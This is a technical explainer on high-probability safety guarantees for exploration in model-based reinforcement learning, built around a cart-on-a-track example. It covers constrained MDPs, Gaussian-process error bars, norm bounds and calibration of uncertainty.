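# High-probability safety guarantees for exploration in model-based reinforcement learning

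## Safety during learning and what a high-probability guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At every time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states, and learning means finding a policy that collects a lot of reward. Errors during learning are harmless in a computer game, but on a robot they can destroy the robot or hurt people nearby. Research on safe exploration asks how an agent can stay within safety limits while it is still learning. Some of this research proves that if the agent has a model of the world whose error bars contain the truth, then with high probability it meets its safety constraint in every episode of learning.

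### A cart between two lines

As an example, an agent controls a motor that pushes a cart along a straight track. The cart must stay between two lines, one painted a metre to the left of the centre and the other a metre to the right. The reward is highest at a loading point just inside the right-hand line, so seeking reward brings the cart close to breaking the safety rule. Each attempt, called an episode, lasts 300 time steps, after which somebody puts the cart back near the centre for the next one.

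The state s is the cart's position and speed, the action a is the push, and the next state is

s′ = f(s, a) + w.

The agent does not know the dynamics f. The term w is process noise (gusts, bumps in the track) with standard deviation σ_w. A model-based agent estimates f from past episodes and tests policies in the estimated model before running one on the real cart. This reduces the number of real episodes needed and makes a safety argument possible, since an agent with a decent model can predict a crossing it has never made.

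Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Besides the reward there is a cost, here 1 for every time step that the cart spends outside the lines and 0 otherwise. Write J_r(π, f) for the expected total reward of a policy π over an episode, and J_c(π, f) for its expected total cost. The agent has to

maximise J_r(π, f) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π, f) ≤ d.

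The cost budget d is the largest expected total cost per episode that counts as safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) lets episodes run indefinitely and gives later costs less weight, using a discount factor γ below 1, but its constraint has the same form. The paper keeps cost separate from reward because an agent with a single score to maximise can raise that score through harmful behaviour, which a separate budget prevents.

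### Safe at the end, or safe all along

The constraint J_c(π, f) ≤ d does not specify which policy π must satisfy it. Many algorithms require this only of the final policy. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, point out that the common methods typically reach a feasible policy only in the limit, after a possibly unbounded number of violations. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make much the same criticism in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Such methods allow a cart to cross the line four hundred times during learning, as long as its final policy satisfies the constraint. This is acceptable if the crossings happen in a simulator.

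Safe exploration is stricter because it requires that J_c(π_n, f) ≤ d in every episode n, including the first, where π_n is the policy the agent runs in episode n. There is no such requirement for reward. As Wendl and colleagues put it, an agent may perform poorly while it learns, as long as it stays safe.

### An average cost or a limit at every step

A limit on expected total cost is one of several ways to formalize the requirement that the cart stay in the safe zone. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Expected total cost is among the most popular, largely because it has the same mathematical form as the reward, so existing algorithms can handle it with little change. Stricter formulations cap the probability that the cart ever leaves the safe zone during an episode, or require a limit to hold at every step.

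One inequality in the survey connects these versions. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. For the cart, a budget of 0.05 therefore implies that it crosses a line in at most 5% of episodes. A budget of 25 gives no useful limit, because a probability never exceeds 1. Limiting crossings to 5% of episodes does not guarantee an expected cost within 0.05, however. A cart that crosses in 5% of episodes and then stays outside for 250 steps has an expected cost of 12.5. Mestres and colleagues conclude more generally that a well-chosen cost can enforce the limit on probability, though the two constraints are not equivalent.

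No policy can guarantee that the cart never crosses a line when the noise is Gaussian, because a gust can be of any size. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) studies almost exactly this cart, whose position x follows x′ = a·x + b·u + w, where u is the control, w is the gust, and a and b are fixed numbers. Even an agent that knows a and b perfectly can only make a crossing unlikely, by aiming short of the lines. Suppose that gusts have a standard deviation of 5 cm and that a crossing in 5% of episodes is acceptable. Splitting the 5% over 300 steps and two lines, as Schiffer and Janson do, gives a margin of about 3.8 standard deviations, so the agent must aim every next position at least 19 cm inside each line. It can therefore aim for the loading point only if that point is at least 19 cm from both lines.

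The right form of safety constraint depends on the consequences of violating it. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) argue that satisfying constraints on average is not suitable for planetary rovers, where one violation can end the mission. Most guarantees for model-based exploration in constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) nonetheless concern averages.

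### The guarantee, word by word

The typical theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ, the expected total cost is at most d in every episode. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves such a guarantee for an algorithm that explores to enlarge its set of safe policies. Wendl and colleagues prove one for SOOPER, which can switch to a cautious policy mid-episode.

"In every episode" means that the probability 1−δ covers all episodes at once. A 95% guarantee for each episode separately would be much weaker. If failures were independent, the chance that 100 episodes all met the budget would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Some guarantees do weaken as training continues. Mestres and colleagues, whose algorithm learns without a model, bound the constraint violation over K policy updates with probability at least 1 − K·δ̄, where δ̄ is the allowance for a single update. Making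 δ̄ small takes few extra trial runs, since the number per update grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ̄. But a 95% guarantee overall requires either fixing the length of training in advance or continuing to increase the number of runs per update.

The phrase "with probability at least 1−δ" refers to randomness in the data. Suppose a thousand laboratories run the same algorithm on identical carts, with δ set to 0.05. The true dynamics are the same in every laboratory, but the gusts differ, so the data differ, and so do the error bars that each agent computes from its data. On average, in at least 950 laboratories, the error bars contain the true dynamics everywhere and at all times. In those laboratories, every policy that the agent runs, from the first episode to the last, has an expected cost within the budget. The theorem guarantees nothing about the remaining laboratories, up to fifty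 on average, though their carts may still be safe. No laboratory can be sure from its own data which group it is in.

So δ is not an accident rate. It is the chance that the agent's whole picture of the cart is wrong somewhere.

That leaves "expected total cost", the phrase that readers most often pass over. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, spell it out in an appendix: the constraint concerns an average over starting states and process noise, and does not guarantee that each trajectory costs at most d. Their high-probability statement is a separate layer, over the randomness of learning. (In their case the probability is 1−2δ, because the algorithm also draws a random sample of models and spends a second δ on the chance that the sample is a bad one.)

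A policy can meet its budget on average and still far exceed it in a single episode. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent steers close to the right-hand line. In nine episodes out of ten, the cart stays inside and the cost is 0. In the tenth, a gust pushes it over the line after 50 steps, and it spends the remaining 250 steps outside, for a cost of 250. The expected cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 250 = 25, which exactly meets the budget. One of the 950 laboratories where the guarantee holds could run this policy for a hundred episodes and see about ten of them cost ten times the budget.

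The constraint does weakly limit the cost of single episodes. Costs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability that an episode costs k times the budget or more is at most 1/k. The cart reaches this bound at k = 10, since a tenth of its episodes cost ten times the budget.

Plain optimisation can produce a milder version of this lopsided example. Castellano and colleagues consider a toy problem with two actions: "left" earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and "right" ends the episode. If expected damage may be at most 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. The number of left moves then follows a geometric distribution, so a sixth of episodes have no damage and about 13% have more than 10 units. If instead damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. Both policies earn an average reward of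 5, but damage varies between episodes only under the average constraint.

Trained agents show a similar pattern on some tasks. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, an October 2026 paper on high-cost episodes, ran 40 episodes with one trained policy per task, under a cost budget of 25, and examined the four with the highest cost. Costs stayed near zero on the locomotion tasks, but on the navigation tasks the highest-cost episodes accumulated violations over much of their length, as the cart does once it is over the line.

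When a cost is lopsided, its expected value is also hard to check. Vignola and colleagues estimate it, as experimenters generally do, by averaging over a finite number of evaluation episodes. The cart's cost has a standard deviation of 75, so an average over ten episodes has a standard error of about 24, nearly the whole budget. About a third of the time, there would be no crossing in any of the ten episodes.

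### Two kinds of uncertainty

The two layers of the guarantee correspond to two sources of uncertainty. The first is epistemic: the agent does not know how far a given push moves the cart, because it does not know the friction or the weight of the load. The model's σ_n(s, a) measures this uncertainty for each state and action after n episodes, and more data can reduce it. The second is process noise from the gusts, and its level, σ_w, does not shrink with practice. An agent that knew f perfectly would have no epistemic uncertainty, but it would still occasionally lose the cart because of the gusts.

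The parameter δ covers epistemic uncertainty, and the expectation covers noise in the coming episode, such as gusts of wind. Gusts in past episodes fall under δ because they distort the data and therefore the error bars. For example, a long run of freak winds during early learning could leave the agent confident but mistaken about the motor, and δ allows for this kind of event.

### Why the agent must know something beforehand

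The guarantee applies from the start, before the agent has collected any data, so the agent needs some prior information about the dynamics. Suppose the cart is 20 cm to the right of the centre and its next position is a·0.2 + b·u plus noise. If a and b can be any numbers, no push u is certain to be safe, because a = 10 and b = 0 would take the cart to 2 metres, before noise, whatever the push. Even with no push, any a above 5 would take the cart past the 1-metre limit, before noise. Schiffer and Janson make the general point that no first action is safe for all possible dynamics. Random exploration doesn't solve this problem because, according to *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), an agent that explores at random must visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad.

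The theorems therefore assume one of three forms of prior knowledge. The first is a safe seed, which is one or more policies known to be safe before learning starts, such as "push gently towards the centre", that the agent can follow safely in its first episodes. As and colleagues suggest obtaining the seed from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.

To go beyond the seed, the agent must assume that the dynamics are regular, so that a push at 40 cm has a similar effect to a push at 41 cm. Otherwise data from one place would carry no information about the next, and the agent could never certify anything it had not already tried. Wachi and colleagues make the same point about an unknown cost function in the 2023 paper. The assumption usually takes the form of a norm bound B, which limits how irregular f can be.

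An initial model gives a first estimate of f and a bound on its error. It may come from old data, or from a simulator if someone is willing to bound how far it differs from reality. A good enough initial model can also provide the seed. Vignola and colleagues assume that at least one policy has a cost of at most d − Δ, for some margin Δ > 0, under every dynamics function the initial model allows. Such a policy is safe on the real cart if the initial model's error bound is correct.

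In practice, gaining this knowledge can require a period of learning that the theorem's guarantee does not cover. In their experiments with the neural-network version of their algorithm, As and colleagues first let the agent collect 200,000 steps of data without penalizing violations. Safety during learning therefore starts only after this warm-up, which supplies less than 5% of all the data. They defend the warm-up as a stand-in for supervised practice under controlled conditions.

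### From error bars to a rule for what to try

Given the prior knowledge, the argument for safety is short. After each episode the agent computes error bars around its estimate of f, of half-width β_n·σ_n(s, a), where the factor β_n makes them wide enough to contain the true dynamics everywhere and in every episode with probability at least 1−δ. All dynamics functions f̃ that fit inside the error bars form the plausible model set. For any policy the agent then asks for the pessimistic cost, the highest expected cost that the policy has under any model in the set. If the truth is in the set,

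J_c(π, f) ≤ (highest J_c(π, f̃) over all plausible f̃),

and an agent that only runs policies whose pessimistic cost is at most d keeps to its budget.

The only uncertainty in the guarantee is whether the error bars hold; if they do, the inequality is certain. The bound on cost is hard to compute in practice, because nobody can search through every plausible model of even a simple cart. The rule for choosing among the permitted policies has little effect on safety. An agent that repeated its safe seed forever would satisfy the guarantee, but the cart would stay near the centre and never reach the loading point. To do better, the agent has to choose policies whose data will shrink the error bars near the line, where it is not yet allowed to go.

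## Confidence sets that must contain the true dynamics

The safety proofs begin by defining exactly what it means for the error bars to contain the true dynamics. Write μ_n(s, a) for the model's prediction of the next state after n episodes. Like σ_n(s, a), it has one entry per component of the state, so the cart has one error bar for position and one for speed. The functions that fit inside all the error bars form the set

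Q_n = { f̃ : |f̃_j(s, a) − μ_{n,j}(s, a)| ≤ β_n·σ_{n,j}(s, a) for all s, all a and all components j }.

The calibration event is that the true dynamics f lie in the confidence set Q_n for every n. The model is well-calibrated if this event has probability at least 1−δ.

As and colleagues use the definition in this form, taking it from *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation* (Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues, 2023), which needs it for only one fixed dataset because it evaluates a policy from recorded data. An agent that refits its model after every episode needs all the sets Q_1, Q_2, … to contain f simultaneously. The agent can then keep only the functions that lie in every set so far, so its set of plausible models never grows.

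The definition requires the error bars to hold at every state and action simultaneously with probability 95%. If they held with probability 95% only at each state and action separately, an agent that passes through 30,000 state-action pairs in a hundred episodes could expect to find the truth outside the bars at 1,500 of them. It could easily do worse, because it searches through many policies for one that looks good, and errors on the favourable side can make a dangerous policy look good. The simultaneous guarantee prevents this in 95% of laboratories, where the bars contain the truth everywhere and the search has no such errors to find.

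Some papers assume that the confidence sets contain the true dynamics. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) assumes this for all times, all states and the actions of both an agent and its adversary, and calls the assumption very common and crucial for exploration. For one kind of model, this property can be proved.

### Gaussian process regression

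That model is Gaussian process regression, which estimates an unknown function f of an input x. Here x consists of the cart's position, its speed and the push. (With several outputs, the agent runs one regression for each.) Before it has any data, the agent treats the values of f at any finite list of inputs as jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and covariances given by a function k(x, x′), called the kernel. A popular choice is the squared exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²). Under this kernel, f has nearly equal values at inputs much closer together than the length scale ℓ, and practically unrelated values at inputs several length scales apart.

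Each observation has the form y_i = f(x_i) + w_i. The noise w_i is the process noise, since the agent learns f from next states that the gusts have already disturbed. Conditioning a Gaussian on data takes only linear algebra, and the result is

μ_n(x) = k_n(x)ᵀ (K_n + ρI)⁻¹ y_n

σ_n²(x) = k(x, x) − k_n(x)ᵀ (K_n + ρI)⁻¹ k_n(x).

Here y_n lists the observations, K_n is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of observed inputs, and k_n(x) lists the kernel values between x and each observed input. The regression uses noise variance ρ, usually σ_w². From here until the discussion of average calibration, n counts observations, and a full episode has 300.

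For example, with a single observation y at x₁ and k(x, x) = 1, the prediction at x is k(x, x₁)·y/(1 + ρ), which is close to y near x₁ and fades to zero far away. The variance is 1 − k(x, x₁)²/(1 + ρ), which is close to zero near x₁ and rises to 1 far away. The variance does not depend on y, so an agent can compute beforehand how much a visit would shrink its error bars, which is useful for planning exploration. For the same reason, σ_n ends up equally small whether a cart lands exactly where the model predicted or half a metre away.

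If f were a random draw from this Gaussian distribution, the interval μ_n ± 2σ_n would contain f(x) with probability about 95% at any one x. But the cart's dynamics are fixed, not random. In *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) point out that they use the Gaussian prior only to design the algorithm. To prove anything about a fixed f, they need an assumption about f itself.

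### What the norm bound B rules out

Each kernel has its own space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Its members are weighted sums of kernel bumps,

f(x) = Σ_i α_i·k(x, x_i), with norm ‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j),

together with the limits of such sums. The assumption is that f belongs to this space and that ‖f‖ ≤ B for a known number B.

The norm measures size and irregularity together. Suppose f equals +1 at one input and −1 at another. Under the squared exponential kernel, a function of norm 1.4 can take these values if the inputs are three length scales apart. At half a length scale the norm must be at least 4.1, and at a tenth of a length scale at least 20. A bound of B = 10 therefore allows such a function at the first two distances but not at the third. More generally, for any kernel with k(x, x) = 1, if the norm of f is at most B, then |f(x)| never exceeds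 B, and the values of f at x and x′ differ by at most B·√(2 − 2k(x, x′)), which is small when x and x′ are close.

We cannot read B directly from the data, and if it is too small, the error bars can fail to contain the true dynamics. That problem needs separate treatment, so we assume for now that B is correct.

### How wide the error bars must be

Chowdhury and Gopalan proved that for a function with ‖f‖ ≤ B, the following width is enough for all x and all n at once, with probability at least 1−δ:

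β_n = B + σ_w·√( 2(Γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ).

They allow any sub-Gaussian noise (noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's), but the formula here is for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_w.

The term B accounts for the regression's bias towards zero where data are sparse, since a function with a large norm can be far from zero there. Even with noiseless observations, the prediction could be off by up to B·σ_n(x).

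The square root pays for noise in the data. Its dependence on δ is mild, because δ enters through a logarithm inside a root. Its dependence on the amount of data comes through the information gain Γ_n, the most that n observations can reveal about f:

Γ_n = max over x₁, …, x_n of ½ ln det(I + K_n/ρ).

With ρ = 0.01, one observation provides ½ ln 101 ≈ 2.31 units of information. A second observation provides another 2.31 if it is far from the first, but only 0.34 if it is at the same place, because the first already provided most of the information available there. Γ_n therefore grows slowly if, after a while, every new input is close to an old one as measured by the kernel.

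How slowly Γ_n grows depends on the kernel. For the squared exponential kernel with m input dimensions, Chowdhury and Gopalan quote a growth rate of (ln n)^(m+1), which is slower in the long run than any positive power of n. Matérn kernels describe rougher functions, whose smoothness is set by a parameter ν, and Γ_n can then grow like a power of n. The exponent available to Chowdhury and Gopalan was m(m+1)/(2ν + m(m+1)), which is about 0.71 for the cart, with its three inputs, when ν = 2.5. Later work lowers the exponent to m/(2ν + m), ignoring logarithms, or 0.375 for the cart. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, 2023) builds on that work.

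The difference matters because β_n grows while σ_n shrinks, and the agent learns only if their product shrinks. The convergence bound of As and colleagues requires Γ_n to grow more slowly than roughly √n, a condition that an exponent of 0.375 meets but 0.71 does not. If the condition fails, safety is unaffected because the error bars still contain the truth, but there is no longer a guarantee that they ever become narrow enough to permit anything new. Similarly, Rothfuss and colleagues' proof that a pessimistic estimate converges to a policy's true value requires Γ_n to grow only like a power of ln n, which excludes the Matérn kernels.

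### Data that the agent chose itself

Textbook error bars assume that the inputs are chosen before any results are seen. An exploring agent chooses its inputs based on earlier results, which can bias even a simple average. Suppose the agent tries a push once. If the gust happened to help, so that the cart landed on the safe side of its true average, the agent moves on. If not, it repeats the push and averages the two results. Even though every gust has mean zero, with gusts of 5 cm the final estimate is on average 1 cm too favourable.

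Even if the agent never changed its policy, the inputs for a cart would depend on past noise from the first episode on. The gust at one time step moves the cart, and the cart's new position is the next input.

Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem covers such data. It requires only that each noise term have mean zero and light tails given everything before it, including the choice of the current input. The proof has two ideas, which are easiest to see in Whitehouse and colleagues' simplified version.

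The first lets the bound hold for all x at once. Noise contributes at most (σ_w/√ρ)·σ_n(x)·N_n to the error at x, where N_n is the size of the accumulated noise after a suitable rescaling by the data. N_n does not depend on x, so bounding it controls the noise error at every state and action simultaneously.

The second takes care of "all n at once". Define

M_n = exp(N_n²/2) / √det(I + K_n/ρ).

This quantity starts at 1, is never negative, and its expected next value never exceeds its present one. It behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one euro and can place only fair or unfavourable bets. Such a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 euros, however long the evening lasts and whatever the betting strategy. This is Ville's inequality: the chance that M_n ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The strategy corresponds to the agent's rule for choosing inputs, which is why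 adaptive choices do no harm. If M_n stays below 1/δ, then N_n² stays below ln det(I + K_n/ρ) + 2 ln(1/δ), and the error bars hold with

β_n = B + (σ_w/√ρ)·√( ln det(I + K_n/ρ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

Here the determinant is computed from the inputs the agent actually visited, so there is no need to calculate the worst case Γ_n. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) recommend using computable widths of this kind in algorithms. With two outputs, such as position and speed, the agent can run each regression at δ/2.

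### One observation, worked through

Suppose the cart's speed and the push applied to it are fixed, and let f(x) be its next position when its current position is x. Lengths are in units of 50 cm, so the gusts, whose standard deviation is 5 cm, have standard deviation 0.1. The prior variance is 1. The agent makes a single observation, at x₁, and the parameters are ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

At x₁ the uncertainty falls from 1 to σ₁ = √(1 − 1/1.01) ≈ 0.0995. The noise term in β₁ is √(ln 101 + 2 ln 20) ≈ 3.26, so β₁ is 5.26 if B = 2 and 13.26 if B = 10. Multiplying β₁ by σ₁(x) and converting to centimetres gives the half-widths of the error bars.

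| Place | Two standard deviations | B = 2 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At x₁ | 10 cm | 26 cm | 66 cm |
| One length scale away | 80 cm | 210 cm | 529 cm |
| Far away | 100 cm | 263 cm | 663 cm |

The lines are a metre from the centre. Without allowing for the next gust, an agent with B = 10 can rely on the push at x₁ only if the predicted landing point is within 34 cm of the centre. The limit is 74 cm with B = 2 and 90 cm with the usual two standard deviations. After a hundred observations at x₁, the half-widths shrink to about 3 cm for B = 2 and 7 cm for B = 10.

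*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) reports that implementations of a popular family of safe optimisation algorithms usually set the width to 2 or some other constant. In the example, a width of 2 can be too narrow even at x₁, the one place the agent has visited. A function of norm 10 can take the value 10 there. The pull towards zero then shifts the prediction by about one standard deviation, so the interval μ₁ ± 2σ₁ misses the truth 16% of the time. Far from x₁, the same kind of function can be 500 cm from zero, and a bar of 100 cm would not contain it.

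Raising the confidence level widens the set comparatively little. When B = 2, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises β₁ from 5.26 to 6.45. Most of the width needed for the guarantee in this example comes from covering an irregular f.

The half-widths also depend on ρ. Chowdhury and Gopalan's original theorem sets ρ slightly above 1, whatever the real noise is. The regression then treats an accurate observation as a very noisy one, and the half-widths at x₁ are about 81 cm for B = 2 and 364 cm for B = 10.

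### Tighter bounds

Whitehouse and colleagues trace the formula used in the example to Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis and note that the central papers on learning with kernels had overlooked it. They give a simpler proof and observe that ρ should depend on the smoothness of the kernel. Choosing ρ this way let them show that a standard optimisation algorithm makes steady progress on Matérn kernels, which earlier analyses could not guarantee in general.

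*Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) addresses noise whose variance differs between observations, as it would if one end of the track were windier than the other. Its inequality weights each observation according to its noise variance, whereas a cruder bound would apply the worst noise level everywhere. It also removes an earlier inequality's dependence on the dimension of the function space, which is infinite for the usual kernels and made the earlier bound vacuous.

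*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) achieves the largest gains. If B = 2, then f is never more than 100 cm from zero, even without data, yet the error bar far from the data in the table above is 263 cm. The excess is the noise term, which the standard formula multiplies by σ_n(x) even where the noisy data have no influence on the prediction. Teutsch and colleagues separate the two sources of error, so their error bar is B times a smaller uncertainty that reflects only missing data, plus a term for the noise that affects the prediction at x.

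For one observation, the separation is easy to do by hand. The error at x₁ is a bias of at most 0.01·B plus 0.99 times a single gust. A sub-Gaussian tail bound keeps the gust term below 0.27 with probability 95%. The half-width is then 14 cm for B = 2 and 18 cm for B = 10, compared with 26 cm and 66 cm from the standard formula. Reserving part of δ for later observations adds about a centimetre. The improvement is greatest when B is large, because B is now multiplied by a number near 0.01 instead of one near 0.1.

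The separation makes the noise term depend on x, so a single number no longer controls it everywhere. Teutsch and colleagues lay a grid over the inputs, bound the noise term at every grid point, and use the continuity of the kernel to cover the gaps. The number of grid points enters through a logarithm, so at δ = 0.05, going from one point to a billion raises the factor on the noise from about 3 to about 7. This slow growth relies on the noise having light tails. If only the variance of the noise is known, the factor for a billion points is about 200,000.

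In simulations with up to 1,000 data points and one to three input dimensions, the new error bars were narrower than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every scenario, and the advantage grew with the dimension. A bound that Fiedler and co-workers published in 2021 was up to 7.5% narrower than the new bars when there was little data, but its width factor grows with the square root of the number of observations, and it soon became wider. On a simple control task with a safety constraint, the controller found a provably safe action from more starting states with the new bars than with Abbasi-Yadkori's.

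Teutsch and colleagues treat the inputs as fixed, which they say distinguishes their work from that of Abbasi-Yadkori and of Chowdhury and Gopalan. As stated, their theorem therefore does not cover a cart whose gusts determine where the next observation is made. A safety proof for reinforcement learning could use these narrower error bars only if the theorem were extended to adaptive data, and it's not obvious how much of the improvement would remain.

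### Calibrated on average

Neural networks have no such theorem. For them, As and colleagues refer to the recalibration method in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018), where "calibrated" has a different meaning. A forecaster that issues a probability distribution for each outcome is calibrated in this sense if, over a long run of forecasts, outcomes fall below the predicted p-quantile a fraction p of the time, for every p between 0 and 1. This property, average calibration, implies that 95% of outcomes land inside the 95% intervals.

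For each outcome in a held-out dataset, the method records which quantile of the trained model's forecast the outcome fell on. It then fits an increasing function R that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the stated 95% quantile, R relabels that quantile as the 80% quantile. Given enough independent data from one distribution, the corrected forecasts are calibrated. Kuleshov and colleagues lowered the calibration error of an approximate Bayesian neural network on each of eight benchmark datasets, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. Rothfuss and colleagues apply a simpler variant to neural dynamics models. For each state component, they multiply all predicted standard deviations by one factor, chosen so that the stated and observed frequencies agree as closely as possible on held-out transitions.

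This improves the forecasts, but calibration is a much weaker property than the safety proofs need. Kuleshov and colleagues mention that a forecast can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring its input, by always predicting the overall distribution of outcomes.

Average calibration also concerns outcomes, which include the effect of the gusts. Suppose a model's prediction of the cart's next position is 3 cm off everywhere, and the model has no epistemic uncertainty. With gusts of 5 cm, its 95% intervals still contain about 91% of outcomes. The model therefore looks nearly calibrated on test data, even though its error bars around f have zero width and miss the true value at every input.

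The most serious gap occurs when the agent changes its policy. Suppose the agent has followed its safe seed and holds out 1,000 transitions for recalibration. Of these, 980 come from the middle of the track and 20 from a strip near the right-hand line, where the rail is slick and the cart always slides further than the model predicts. The model's 95% intervals contain 950 of the 980 outcomes in the middle and none of the 20 in the strip, so overall coverage is exactly 95%. The outcomes can also be distributed so that every other quantile is correct, and recalibration then changes nothing.

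Now the agent tries a policy that heads for the loading point and spends 200 of its 300 steps in the strip. The intervals contain about 97% of outcomes during the first 100 steps and none after that, so coverage over the episode drops to 32%. All the misses in the strip are toward the line. The model was calibrated for the policy that collected the data, and it fails in the region the new policy was designed to reach.

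Rothfuss and colleagues describe the same shift in general terms, noting that the policy under evaluation may visit states and actions that have few or no examples in the data. They say that recalibrating their neural models does not guarantee calibration in the sense of their theorem, though the resulting estimates were reliably conservative in their experiments.

With a Gaussian process and the proved width, by contrast, if the seed had never covered the strip, σ_n there would be close to its prior value. The error bars would extend well past the line, and the agent would have to stay out until nearby data had narrowed them. Without measurements in the strip, this caution depends on the kernel, the noise level and the bound B, which a held-out dataset from the middle of the track cannot confirm.

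## When the constants behind the error bars are unknown

The width β_n of the error bars depends on the norm bound B and the noise level σ_w, which someone must supply before learning starts. Several theorems also need a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a function can change: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′. The failure probability δ covers unlucky gusts, which mislead only a few of the thousand laboratories with identical carts. It does not cover mistakes in these constants, and a B that is too small is wrong in every laboratory.

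The noise level is the easiest of the three to find. An engineer can repeat one safe action many times and measure how much the results vary. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) requires only samples of the noise, not a formula for it. But it still requires the user to know the norm of the unknown function.

### Why engineers can rarely supply B

There are several exact formulas for the norm, and Fiedler and colleagues went through them looking for one that an engineer could use. For any kernel, the norm is the limit of lower bounds computed from the exact values of f at finitely many inputs. Adding inputs raises the lower bound but never gives an upper one. For suitable kernels that depend only on x − x′, the squared norm is also proportional to

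∫ |f̂(ω)|² / k̂(ω) dω,

where f̂ and k̂ are the Fourier transforms of the function and the kernel. Because k̂ is small at high frequencies, rapid wiggles in f make the integral large. This is useful as intuition, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to get from realistic prior knowledge to a number. In their 2025 follow-up for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues conclude that typical engineering knowledge does not at present yield an upper bound on the norm. They worry much less about the assumption that the norm is finite, which is all that many other analyses of kernel methods need.

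For the cart, the norm of f can depend on details that no engineer would mention. Suppose joints in the rail, at seven places 5 cm apart, shift the cart's next position alternately by +1 mm and −1 mm. With a squared exponential kernel whose length scale is 50 cm, and positions measured in units of 50 cm, any function that takes these seven values has a norm above 1,200. (With five places, the lower limit is about 31.) These shifts are harmless to the cart, but if the rest of f has norm 2, adding them makes the norm of f more than a hundred times a bound of B = 10.

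### Why fitting the kernel breaks the proof

Practitioners usually choose the length scale by fitting it to the data, and they often refit it as data arrive. The proved width applies to a kernel fixed in advance, but refitting makes the kernel depend on past noise. It also changes what B means, because each kernel has its own norm.

A single kernel bump with a length scale of 10 cm has norm 1 under its own kernel. If the fitted length scale is 14 cm, the same bump has norm 1.9. At 15 cm its norm is infinite, so no value of B is large enough. An agent could easily overestimate the length scale if its safe seed keeps it in the middle of the track, where f may vary more slowly than near the lines.

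Fiedler and colleagues tested such a mismatch by giving the algorithm a length scale four times too long. They report safety violations in 12.57% of all runs but only 9.43% for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because the overall rate cannot exceed the rate for the worst function, but both are far above the 1% they had allowed.

Some researchers have tried to include the kernel's parameters in the guarantee. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, use the data to compute a confidence region for these parameters, then derive an error bound from that region. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) uses the probability distribution of the Gaussian process instead of the norm, with parameters set from prior knowledge. Fiedler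 and colleagues consider bounds of this second kind unsuitable for hard safety limits because they treat the true function as a random draw.

### What a wrong B does to safety

The clearest measurements come from safe Bayesian optimisation, in which an algorithm tunes a few parameters, such as a controller's gains, by running one experiment after another. Every setting x it tries must keep some quantity f(x), such as the cart's clearance from the line, above a limit h.

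The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and co-workers published in 2015. It starts from at least one setting known to be safe and fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. The lower end of the error bar, μ_n(x) − β_n·σ_n(x), is a cautious estimate of f(x). If this estimate minus L times the distance from x to a new setting is still at least h, SafeOpt counts the new setting as safe. It then tries the most uncertain of the safe settings that might be the best or whose results might show that more settings are safe.

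The error bars are the same as those for learned dynamics, with the same β_n and B, so a wrong B invalidates both. The shortcut of using a constant width, typically 2, 3 or 4, also appears in both settings. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used the proved width. Their list of implementations with heuristics includes a well-known method by Koller and co-workers for safe exploration with a learned dynamics model. One reason for the shortcuts is that the older formulas for β_n were hard to evaluate and often gave error bars too wide to allow any exploration.

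To test the constant 2, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of norm 10 on the interval from −2 to 2. For each function, they drew 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy observations, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel and checked whether the function stayed within μ ± 2σ everywhere. The function left this band in 27% of the datasets on average. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, which suggests that the band failed nearly always for some functions and hardly ever for others.

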